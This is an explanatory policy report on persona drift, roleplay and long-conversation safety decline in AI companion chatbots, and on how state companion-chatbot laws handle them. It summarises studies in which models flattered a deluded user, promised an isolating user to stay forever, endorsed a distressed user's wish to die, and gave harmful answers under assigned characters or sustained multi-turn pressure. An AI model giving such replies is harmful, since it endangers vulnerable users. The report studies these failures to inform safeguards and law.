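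Ordinary questions can also bring a model back to its assistant character. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of illegal financial information and answered unethical requests. After several practical questions, it returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. A user who talks only about their distress may never send a message that has this effect.

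### Does drift lead to harmful replies?

Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening exchanges in which Qwen played various roles, then followed each with 440 different harmful questions. The further an opening had moved Qwen from the assistant character, the more often it gave a harmful answer. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harmful answers.

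The harmfulness of the answers also depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the default seems to make harmful characters possible but not inevitable.

The researchers assigned these roles, so the correlation does not measure what happens when a model drifts without being asked. Their case studies are closer to that situation. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new form of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Qwen promised to stay forever with a user who had decided never to talk to anyone else. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and missed the emergency. These cases show that drift and dangerous replies can occur together, but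 not how often this happens with real users.

### What did limiting the movement achieve?

Lu and colleagues also tried to stop the drift with "activation capping", which prevents the activations from moving too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along that axis, and τ is the lower limit on that position. If τ is 10, the formula changes nothing when the model is at 12. When the model is at 7, the formula moves it back to 10 without changing the rest of its activations.

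The researchers tested capping on prompts that use an assigned character to obtain harmful content. Without a cap, these prompts worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while asking the same harmful questions directly worked at most 4.5 per cent of the time. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama. If the uncapped rates for those two models were between 65 and 89 per cent, roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts would still have worked with capping.

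Capping the model barely lowered its scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers tried many settings and reported the one that best balanced safety and performance, so the result may make the method look somewhat better than it is. They also did not test how well a capped model writes fiction or plays a character that a user has good reason to want.

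When they replayed the case studies with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion and Llama recognised the user's distress. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reran the conversation about AI consciousness and capped Qwen only while it was writing its replies, which was enough to keep them near the assistant's end.

An operator needs access to a model's internal activity to use this method, and operators that rent a model from another company usually don't have that access. The three models were also much less capable than the best ones available, and Lu and colleagues do not settle how to build capping into a commercial product.

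### Later tests of the idea

A study of two smaller models supports the finding about emotional users. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of more specific features, to find those that are active when a model is immersed in a character. One such feature was active in 4.3 per cent of Gemma's replies as the ordinary assistant, but in up to 23 per cent when users expressed stress. Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama moved into it over several turns. The result was often theatrical wording or stage directions, which are strange but not necessarily harmful.

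In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models part of a long, real programming session and then asked them personal questions. A model that had drifted might name a favourite programming language instead of replying that it has no preferences. In 17 of the models, the score for how assistant-like the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 3, changed by at least 0.3 points. The change usually appeared early and did not grow with the length of the session.

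Ding and colleagues also tested the Assistant Axis in Qwen. Pushing the model back along the axis restored its internal position but did not make its answers more assistant-like. The axis may therefore not control every form of drift, and an operator that monitored only a model's internal position could think it had fixed the drift when users still encountered it.

Their measurements are also limited by their reliance on AI judges to score the answers. When five of these judges scored the larger collection of 57 sessions, their scores differed even on whether the average model had become more or less assistant-like, though their rankings of the models were more consistent. Newer models are not necessarily more stable. Among models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted the most, by 1.20 points, while GPT-6 hardly drifted at all.

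Ding and colleagues found that a short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI assistant restored the usual style of answer in nearly all the models they tested. The reminders in the companion laws are for the user and need not reach the model. A reminder to the model would be easy to add, but the evidence for it is limited. The wording they tested included the claim that the models had no preferences, and some of the test questions that followed were about preferences. They also did not test the reminder with distressed users.

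### When the user asks for a character

Roleplay can change which requests a model refuses, as it did when ChatGPT offered Adam Raine a fictional pretext. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a test in which models plan crimes in a simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 4.5 per cent of the time by default. When the researchers told it that someone would carry out the plans in the real world and that it would bear responsibility, it refused 73.2 per cent of the time. The fictional setting had made Claude less likely to refuse, but it made no difference to six models from other companies, which never refused under any description of the task.

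A model remains partly the assistant when it plays someone else. Danilov and colleagues found that their four roleplay characters, including a teacher and a dog, kept many of the assistant's features. One feature, which leads the model to validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 per cent of replies from every character. Characters in stories that the model narrated mostly lacked these features. The overlap between the assistant and its roleplay characters may help explain why some safeguards survive roleplay, but it also suggests that a character can inherit the assistant's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

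*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from real users. The researchers interviewed 16 adults who used roleplay companions. They also built a platform modelled on Character.AI, using GPT-4.1 and popular Character.AI characters. They had 102 adults chat with the characters on this platform for a week, which produced 17,305 exchanges. A moderation tool flagged about 17 per cent of these exchanges, and the researchers checked the flagged cases.

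| Kind of content | Share of all exchanges | How characters typically responded |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 9.6% | Rarely refused |
| Harassment | 6.7% | Generally continued in character |
| Self-harm | 0.4% | Generally continued in character |
| Sexual content | 0.1% | Refused explicit requests in character |
| Hate | Less than 0.1% | Refused in character |

Deng and colleagues did not count refusals, so the descriptions of responses come from example conversations. Still, the same model kept some limits and dropped others while playing a character. This suggests an operator can make a character obey a rule without stopping the story.

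Much of the flagged violence may have been harmless. In the researchers' example, a participant acted out a sword fight with an anime villain. Among people with little depression, loneliness or anxiety, 24 per cent of exchanges were flagged, compared with 6 to 11 per cent in the three more vulnerable groups. An operator that treated every flag as a danger sign would therefore concentrate on the people who seemed least at risk.

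Self-harm is rarer and harder to interpret. One participant with high scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety asked a chatbot playing a character from a television crime drama whether he would prefer death or prison. The chatbot chose death, as the character might in the series. The participant could have been a fan asking about the plot or someone thinking about their own life, and the chatbot could not reliably distinguish the two.

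Roleplay can also affect people after it ends. One interviewee said a harsh character's replies had "fueled" their anger and stayed in their head, making them blunter with other people. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) uses the word "bleed", a term for emotions that carry over from a game into a player's life. It notes that novels, films and games have conventions that separate fiction from reality, while chatbots still lack them.

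### When playing a character is the product

If a general-purpose assistant begins to speak as a jealous lover, something has gone wrong. On a companion app, such as the one Sewell Setzer used, the operator may have designed the chatbot to speak that way. Keeping such a chatbot close to an assistant persona could make it safer but would also change the product.

Developers' safety tests may miss these risks. Deng and colleagues note that developers usually test a model as an assistant or in a few other fixed roles, while a roleplay platform may offer a vast number of characters. They want developers to test a wide range of personalities, and they want platforms to test the characters and memory settings they use.

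Removing villainous characters would not be enough to prevent harmful replies. Liao and colleagues tested a best friend, a therapist and a bully on Character.AI, and each averaged at least 12 harmful behaviours per conversation. Juneja and Lomidze avoided characters with names such as "Alice the Bully" because these might have inflated the results, but the two neutral romantic partners they tested still produced harmful replies. Even without an assigned character, Grok 4.3 averaged 12 harmful behaviours per conversation in the Singapore test, about as many as the companion configuration with the fewest.

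Strict rules could damage legitimate uses of fiction. People use chatbot characters to tell stories, play games and practise difficult conversations, and a story may need a convincing murderer or a frightened child. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models play less moral characters less faithfully, and linked this to safety training. A rule that made every character behave like a careful assistant would make these portrayals even less faithful.

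### Do the bans hold inside fiction?

The Washington State Legislature requires reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from claiming to be human, "including when asked", and from producing output that "refutes or conflicts with" the AI disclosure. This protects adults as well as minors. According to GovBuddy, Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human".

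Of the three clauses, only the one in Article 48 mentions fiction. In the New York State Senate text, it prohibits features that suggest to minors that the companion is "a real or fictional individual or character" that is human, alive or experiences human emotions. The table applies the three clauses to some examples and leaves out other rules in the same laws, such as those on romance.

| What the chatbot does | Washington | Adam's Law | Article 48 |
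|---|---|---|---|
| Answers yes when a user sincerely asks whether it is human | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Plays a sailor in an agreed story and says he is afraid | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| Tells the user that it has become conscious | Not covered unless it also claims to be human | Covered | Probably covered, as a suggestion that it is alive |
| Narrates a story about a frightened sailor | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

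The sailor is a hard case in Washington because the disclosure describes the chatbot as "not human" and a sailor is human. Read literally, the rule would stop adults from talking to human characters. A court could avoid that result by treating the line as part of a story that both sides understand, or by finding that reasonable measures do not include banning fiction. Both arguments are weaker if the user stops playing and seriously asks whether anyone is there. The words "including when asked" suggest that the chatbot must then break character, but it first has to detect that the question is serious.

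Adam's Law is similarly unclear about whose feelings a character is describing. An operator could argue that the fear is the sailor's and that nobody has claimed the chatbot can feel. But a child who has talked to the same character every night for months may not distinguish the character from the chatbot. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the character kept talking about its feelings outside any recognisable plot.

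Labelling a chatbot's words as fiction may not satisfy every statute or protect the user. In a sample conversation from *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to adolescents, a teenager asks the chatbot to say "I love you". The chatbot declines to say it as though it were true, but agrees to say it in a clearly labelled pretend voice. Since it has denied having the feeling, it has probably not made the claim that Adam's Law restricts. The label may not help under Article 48, because the pretend voice could count as a fictional character with human emotions. Someone who says they need to hear the words may also be comforted by them whatever the chatbot says first.

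New York's rule is the easiest to apply, but it prohibits a lot of harmless fiction. A history app could not let a 16-year-old interview a simulated Abraham Lincoln. The rule would also prohibit a talking dragon, which is alive even though it is not human. An operator could offer minors narrated stories instead, but none of these studies tested whether those are safer than roleplay.

### What does the game exemption leave open?

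Washington's law exempts a chatbot that is a feature of a video game if it is "limited to replies related to the video game" and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything outside the game. Adam's Law takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, which has a nearly identical exemption. Article 48 exempts some customer-service, technical and workplace tools but not games. It covers only generative AI, so it does not apply to a game character whose lines were written in advance.

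Suppose a language model plays an innkeeper in a fantasy game, and the innkeeper complains that her feet hurt. Washington and California exempt the character if it can talk only about the game. New York would require the operator to keep that feature from minors and from anyone whose age the operator has not established.

The exemption is too narrow to cover most roleplay apps, because their characters can talk about almost anything. It may even be too narrow for some games. A language model that normally stays on topic may go off topic if a player tries hard enough, and Washington's text is unclear about whether the operator loses its exemption after one such conversation.

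The exemption also leaves a gap for characters that stay on the subject. The innkeeper could praise a child extravagantly, plead with them not to log off and sell them gifts to keep her friendship, without mentioning anything outside the game. Washington's rules against manipulative engagement would not apply to her, although the child might become as attached to her as to a character in a companion app.

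### No duty to check for stability

The clauses regulate statements a chatbot makes after it has left its default character or while it plays another one. An operator could comply by using a classifier to block phrases such as "I am human", without finding out whether long emotional conversations change the model's behaviour in other ways.

The risk assessment that Adam's Law requires before a release comes closest to a check for drift, but the law does not mention drift and lets the operator choose most of the tests. One assessment may also cover "a comparable set of companion chatbots". A platform with thousands of characters could argue that they are comparable because they share a model, even though some may differ from the assistant character much more than others.

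Adults don't have even that protection. Qwen's reply to the user who believed they were discovering a new form of AI consciousness would not break Washington's rule, because the chatbot never claimed to be human.

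## Why do safeguards weaken in long conversations?

Long conversations can be more dangerous than short ones because they give a chatbot more chances to fail and because, in some models, each reply becomes more likely to fail as the conversation goes on. In recent tests, some models got much worse within a few turns, while others changed little. The memory rules in Adam's Law and Article 48 limit what a chatbot can carry from one session into the next, but they do little about a decline within a single session.

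### What the companies have reported

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This is good evidence that the problem existed, because OpenAI has the most data on ChatGPT and was admitting a flaw in its own product, but OpenAI did not say how often it happened.

That October, OpenAI described a new test of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because they were likely to make a model fail. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that new safety work had increased safe responses in long conversations by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50 per cent increase could be a rise from 60 to 90 per cent or from 20 to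 30.

The improvement did not continue steadily. OpenAI's August safety report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), includes a test in which a simulated user adapts to what the chatbot writes, scored by the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. On self-harm, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 81.6 per cent, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 96.7 per cent, and its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 90.1 per cent. The share of messages that broke the rules therefore tripled between the last two models, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. On the company's standard self-harm test, which scores only the final reply, those two models scored almost the same, at 93.7 and 93.4 per cent.

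OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol online, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. It also chose difficult cases for the test, so the scores do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in severe cases where the danger emerges from the broader context.

Anthropic's results are also mixed. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 over many turns, though its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. It found that some responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse in Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and said that changes to Claude.ai's system prompt had largely fixed the problems. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models,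 but performed about the same as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations.

Single-turn and multi-turn safety can therefore change independently, so a model that scores well on one still needs to be tested on the other. A fix in the Claude.ai system prompt also protects only people who use Claude.ai. A company that builds a companion app on the same model has to write its own safety instructions.

### More turns, more chances to fail

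A long conversation is riskier even if the safeguards never weaken. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.5 per cent chance of giving a dangerous reply at each risky turn, such as a message about suicide. The chance of at least one dangerous reply in n risky turns is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The table compares this constant rate with one that rises evenly from 0.5 per cent at the first risky turn to 2 per cent at the 200th.

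| Risky turns | Chance of at least one failure, constant rate | Chance of at least one failure, rising rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 22% | 29% |
| 200 | 63% | 92% |

Two hundred risky turns is a lot, but it can happen. Adam Raine's parents counted 213 mentions of suicide in his messages to ChatGPT.

The formula assumes that turns are independent, so a safe response to one risky turn doesn't make a safe response to the next any more likely. But failures probably cluster in certain conversations. In an extreme case, one conversation in 200 might fail at every risky turn and the rest never. The average failure rate per risky turn would still be 0.5 per cent, but the chance that a given conversation contained a failure would also stay at 0.5 per cent, however long it lasted. Most real chatbots probably fall between this case and full independence.

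The constant and rising rates give almost the same result over ten turns, so a short test could miss a decline that makes a large difference over 200.

Limiting the length of conversations reduces the risk per turn only if length is part of the cause and the risk resets in each new conversation. By the same arithmetic, if the risk per turn is constant, splitting 200 risky turns into 20 conversations of ten leaves the overall risk at 63 per cent. If the risk per turn rises during a conversation but returns to 0.5 per cent at the start of each new one, the same split lowers the overall risk from 92 to 66 per cent.

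Per-message scores can also make a chatbot seem safer than it is over a whole conversation. If failures were independent, a model that followed the rules in 96.7 per cent of its messages would have a 29 per cent chance of breaking them at least once in ten replies. If it followed them in 90.1 per cent of its messages, the chance would be 65 per cent.

### Does each reply become more likely to fail?

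*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models in September. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, either to get specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or to get dangerous information about building weapons. The classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

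For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of each message and followed every branch, producing 2,048 complete conversations per run, with ten runs for each model and request. For long ones, they ran 2,500 conversations for each model and request. They describe these as 101 turns deep, but that counts both sides' messages, so the chatbot wrote 51 replies in each.

| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
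|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came within six replies, long before a conversation would normally fill the context window, and it then slowed. If Llama's safe conversations on the medical request had kept becoming unsafe at the early rate and none had recovered, less than 0.1 per cent of replies would have been safe at the end. The actual figure was 22 per cent, so either some conversations recovered or some were much less likely to become unsafe than others.

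This is strong evidence that a good first reply does not guarantee good later ones, but it comes from three fairly small models and two requests. The final percentages include conversations that had gone wrong much earlier, so they do not measure how often new failures begin late. Salmani and Lewis used one automated judge without checking its labels against human ratings, and they caution that the increasingly hostile context could influence such a judge. The simulated user, who insists on dangerous information, also poorly represents a lonely teenager.

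An October study, *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested companion characters over fewer turns. The researchers wrote 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a character and a situation that tests for one of 13 kinds of harm, such as manipulation or self-harm. Ten models played the characters in conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. Claude Sonnet 5 marked a conversation unsafe if the character clearly showed the harmful behaviour at any point, and its judgements agreed closely with human ones.

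| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 7.0% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 35.1% | 44.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 40.5% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Average of all ten models | 9.8% | 19.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |

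These increases could occur without any safeguard weakening, because a seven-turn conversation has seven replies that could fail. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 16 per cent first did so in the last two turns, compared with about 25 per cent if the risk had been the same at every turn. New failures became rarer toward the end, perhaps because the conversations most likely to fail had already done so.

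Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash levelled off after five turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Seven turns are too few to show that these models would remain stable for hours. The researchers also told the simulated users to press for a failure, so the percentages don't measure how often the models fail with ordinary users.

Over longer stretches, the effect of length depends on the behaviour. *DelusionEval* found that length affected GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour but found no clear effect on its sycophancy. *ContextEcho* found that drift usually did not grow with length. Some models do become less safe in long contexts, but length does not inevitably cause this.

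### What could cause the decline?

Instructions at the start of a conversation may lose influence as the conversation grows. When a model predicts the next token, a part of the network called attention gives each earlier token a weight. The weights add up to one, so new text can reduce the share that goes to the instructions. A 500-token instruction makes up half of a 1,000-token conversation but only 1 per cent of a 50,000-token one. Its influence need not fall with its share of the text, because models don't weight all tokens equally and training can teach them to keep attending to instructions. The early experiment on Llama 2, whose results its researchers attributed to "attention decay", supports this account for characters assigned in the system prompt.

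Safeguards that come from training are harder to explain this way, because they are in the model's parameters and don't recede as the text grows. They may fail because long conversations differ from their training examples. Salmani and Lewis point out that developers mostly train safety on short, single requests. Dohnány and colleagues argue that chatbots behave most predictably on text that resembles their training data, whereas some real conversations last for days. OpenAI's reported gains fit this explanation, since the company had trained its models to recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation. But it also made other changes, and the published results do not separate their effects.

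A model may also imitate the conversation so far. Once it has complied with a harmful request, its reply becomes part of the text it continues, and complying again fits the pattern. Salmani and Lewis found that the simulated user's messages generally became less harmful over time, as scored by the classifier, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the conversation history affected the replies as well as the latest message. But a follow-up that looks innocent can still serve a harmful aim, and the researchers did not isolate the cause.

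Logs of delusional conversations also suggest that a chatbot's earlier replies contribute to later failures, because its earlier delusional messages predicted later ones. But Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis, which measures how close the model is to its default assistant persona, depended mostly on the user's latest message. An experiment could test the effect of earlier replies by taking a conversation that went wrong, replacing the chatbot's bad replies with good ones, and asking the same final question. If the answer improved, the earlier replies were part of the cause.

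Sometimes a safeguard fails without having weakened, because the danger is spread over messages that look harmless individually. The clearest experimental support comes from Peart and colleagues, who found that models coped worse with warning signs spread over 21 turns than with the same signs together. OpenAI describes a similar problem, in which earlier signs of distress change the meaning of an ordinary request. The remedy is to make the model connect those signs, and repeating its instructions might not help.

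Summaries and memory are the explanations with the least evidence. If a user mentions an overdose early on, and the software later condenses the conversation into a paragraph about homework, that mention is lost. Memory can instead preserve something harmful, such as a delusion. If it records as fact that the user's invention will transform medicine, every new conversation starts from that belief.

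OpenAI's safety summaries, which are notes on earlier warning signs, can contain mistakes even though they are written for that purpose. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI gave them an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A general-purpose summary may do worse because it is meant to save space, not to preserve warnings.

### What the memory rules prevent

Under Adam's Law, "persistent conversational memory" is off by default for children, and only a parent can turn it on. The text from GovBuddy defines this as using earlier conversations in later ones, except for information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply the user's preferences. The exception for preferences could be a loophole, because an operator might argue that a child's favourite character and its way of speaking are preferences, and so could carry over much of the relationship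 that the rule would otherwise interrupt.

The rules are looser from the age of 16. Operators may store old conversations for a teenager to reopen, as long as they don't use them to build a lasting profile. It also appears that they may leave memory on by default if they have effective guardrails against "degradation of the operator's child safety measures". These can include controls that stop memory from reviving risky topics, or "research-backed technical controls, including limits on multiturn conversations".

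This clause refers to the problem OpenAI described, but it applies only to memory. An operator that leaves memory off does not need the guardrails, even if its safeguards fail after an hour of continuous conversation. Limiting multi-turn conversations is only one option, and the law does not set a maximum number of turns or specify what research would be enough to support a control.

Reopening old conversations weakens the protection further. Adam's Law ends a session after an hour by default, but a 16-year-old can return to the same conversation the next day with all the earlier messages still in the context window. After a month of daily one-hour sessions, the chatbot could be continuing a conversation with 30 hours of messages. The default seems to rule this out for younger children, because the exception for stored conversations applies only from age 16.

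New York's rule covers less information but is stricter about it. Article 48, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits features that use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if the minor gave it more than twelve hours earlier "or in any previous user session". A parent can't switch the feature back on. Because the clause covers only personal information the user provided, a chatbot could still carry over a fictional plot or its own claim to be conscious, although another clause of Article 48 would restrict the claim itself.

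The table shows how the memory rules apply to some examples, assuming no parent has changed the settings. It leaves out other rules, such as those on what the chatbot may say.

| What happens | Adam's Law, under 16 | Adam's Law, 16 and 17 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot uses what the child wrote 40 minutes ago in the same session | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The next day, the chatbot brings up the child's belief that classmates are watching them | Not allowed by default | Allowed if the child reopens the conversation, or if memory has guardrails | Prohibited |
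| The next day, the chatbot continues a story that contains nothing personal | Not allowed by default, unless it counts as a preference | Allowed if the child reopens the conversation, or if memory has guardrails | Allowed |
| The next day, the chatbot responds more carefully because the child mentioned suicide | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited if read literally |

Starting a new conversation could help a child whose delusion has grown over weeks, because it removes the chatbot's earlier endorsements from the context window, so the next reply doesn't continue them. But the child still has the belief and can state it again. Children can also undo the reset, as one adult in the chat logs did by pasting the same text into new conversations.

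### What can still go wrong within one session

The memory rules let the chatbot use everything the child has written in a session, for up to twelve hours in New York. In tests, the models that Salmani and Lewis studied had lost much of their reliability by the sixth reply, and most failures in the seven-turn *CompanionSafe* conversations began within three turns. A child could easily exchange that many messages in ten minutes, so even a one-hour limit would end the session long after this kind of failure had begun.

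Other clauses apply throughout a session. The New York State Senate's text prohibits unsafe features "at any point", so a reply that facilitates self-harm can break the law whether it is the chatbot's first or its 200th. Adam's Law requires a protocol to reduce the risk that a chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child, and does not limit that duty to short conversations. These clauses give operators a reason to keep safeguards from weakening, but an operator that tests only opening replies may not discover that they have weakened until a child is hurt.

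The risk assessment in Adam's Law leaves that gap open because the law does not say how long test conversations must be. Salmani and Lewis note a similar omission in Europe, where the AI Act and its 2025 code of practice make evaluation part of managing serious risks but do not explicitly address the limits of single-turn tests.

### The cost of forgetting a crisis

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks it an ordinary question about a medicine. If the chatbot still has access to Monday's conversation, it can respond with care, ask whether she is safe and direct her to help. Otherwise, it has no reason to treat her question differently from a homework question.

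California's exemption for safety information allows an operator to keep Monday's warning, but the memory rule doesn't require it to. New York's clause has no such exemption and, read literally, could stop the chatbot from using the warning on Tuesday, or even an hour later on Monday if the girl had closed the app and started a new session. Article 48 also prohibits unsolicited questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the minor has asked, so the chatbot might not be able to find out again by asking how she has been feeling.

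OpenAI's tests suggest that this could matter. The company reported that its updates, which included the safety summaries, improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases where danger became clear only across several conversations. It published neither the starting rate nor results for the summaries alone, so we can't work out how many dangerous replies New York's rule might cause. But the rule could plausibly lead to more of them, because a model can't connect two warning signs if it has access to only one.

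An operator would have a weak argument that a risk flag is its own assessment and not information "acquired from the user", because the assessment comes from what the girl wrote. The operator's duty under Article 47 to detect suicidal thoughts is a better argument for keeping the flag. The attorney general could confirm in regulations that this duty takes priority, but an amendment would be safer. The amendment could let operators keep short notes on serious risks for a limited time and prohibit any other use of them, much as OpenAI says it already does.

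## Do the laws cover the people and products involved in harm?

In the largest collection of cases, most people were adults and about two-thirds had used ChatGPT. The broader laws cover general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT, but almost all their rules on chatbot behavior protect only minors. New York's Article 47 protects adults but may not cover ChatGPT.

### What counts as a companion chatbot?

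California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its operator intends. The chatbot must give human-like responses, be able to sustain a relationship over many conversations and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says the definition is therefore likely to cover some general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. Washington's test is similar but leaves out social needs.

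Oregon's definition covers a chatbot only if its purpose is to simulate a sustained relationship and it does so by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) gives almost the same test for Article 47. An assistant that remembers users and discusses their troubles might fall outside both laws if it rarely asks about feelings unprompted.

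Colorado's and Nebraska's definitions do not require a relationship. Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) covers publicly accessible software that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", and Colorado's wording is similar. The law firm Seyfarth describes Colorado's act as aimed at general-purpose chatbots for consumers. Article 48 is broader still and covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses".

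The table applies these definitions to three products.

| Definition | Companion app | General-purpose assistant with memory | Downloaded model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear who the operator is |
| Oregon | Covered if it meets all three conditions | Doubtful | Doubtful, but the software that runs it may be covered |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered | Possibly covered |
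| Nebraska | Covered | Covered | Possibly covered, unless it is mainly for developers or researchers |
| New York Article 47 | Covered if it meets all three conditions | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| New York Article 48 | Covered | Covered | Unclear who the operator is |

New York's two definitions leave a gap for adults. Article 47 exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the operator of a general-purpose assistant has a second argument that the law does not apply. Article 48 uses Article 47's definition without its exemptions and adds the broader category, but it protects only minors and people whose age the operator has not established. An adult in New York who confides in ChatGPT may therefore have no legal right to a reminder or a crisis referral. OpenAI would also find it harder to rely on Article 47 as a reason to keep notes on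 a teenager's earlier warning signs.

### A model on the user's own computer

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a company's servers. The companion laws impose duties on an operator who provides a chatbot or makes it available. People who run a model only for themselves aren't providing it to anyone, so a prosecutor would have to treat another party as the operator, such as the developer, the website that hosts the model or the maker of the chat software.

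Colorado's draft rules may cover a model's developer. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would count offering a service to a third party "through sale, licensing, or other means" as making it publicly available, though a developer could reply that a file of parameters is not a service. Nebraska protects a model's developer from liability when another company builds a chatbot on the model and breaks the law. Oregon's definition of a platform includes software that "allows or facilitates operation of" a companion, so it could cover an app for running companion characters at home.

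Even if a court settled who was responsible, most of the measures would not work when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. The developer can't see the conversation, so it can't estimate the user's age, detect a crisis or show a timed notice. It can train the model to respond safely before releasing it, but users can retrain their copies or change the system prompt. These limits don't excuse a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers for customers, because it controls the service like any other operator.

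Most known cases involve products that companies host, which suggests the gap has mattered little so far. But this evidence is biased, because harm from a model on a home computer is less likely to come to light. There are no company records, and the family has no obvious company to sue.

### Which exemptions matter?

- **Customer service and productivity.** Washington exempts these tools only if they do not sustain a relationship and produce output likely to elicit emotional responses. Article 48 requires that a customer-service or research tool be unable to respond on other topics, so a general-purpose assistant would not qualify. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) warns that the line is unclear in Oregon and Washington for customer-service chatbots that remember users and personalise their replies.
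- **Voice assistants.** California and Washington exempt a stand-alone smart speaker only if it does not sustain a relationship or produce output likely to elicit emotional responses. Oregon and Nebraska have no such condition. A child could talk to a speaker every night about being lonely, and neither law would apply.
- **Narrow topics.** Nebraska exempts a chatbot whose outputs relate to "a narrow and discrete topic". An app that talked only about break-ups might claim this exemption. Colorado's version, in the April text of Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), applied only if the chatbot could not produce sexually explicit output or maintain a dialogue about suicide or self-harm. In a letter of July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum asked the state to clarify the exemption.
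- **Features of other apps.** Nebraska exempts a feature of software that is not itself a conversational AI service. Read literally, this could exempt a companion inside a social media app. Colorado senators considered the same problem in May. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* exempts features of other software but not those that simulate emotional companionship or belong to a social media platform.
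- **Education and work.** Adam's Law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and employers that offer one only to their staff. It does not exempt schools. Washington exempts narrow teaching tools that do not offer open-ended companionship.

Until 2032, Adam's Law requires audits only for operators with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a small companion app could run for years without an audit. The American Innovators Network had objected that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

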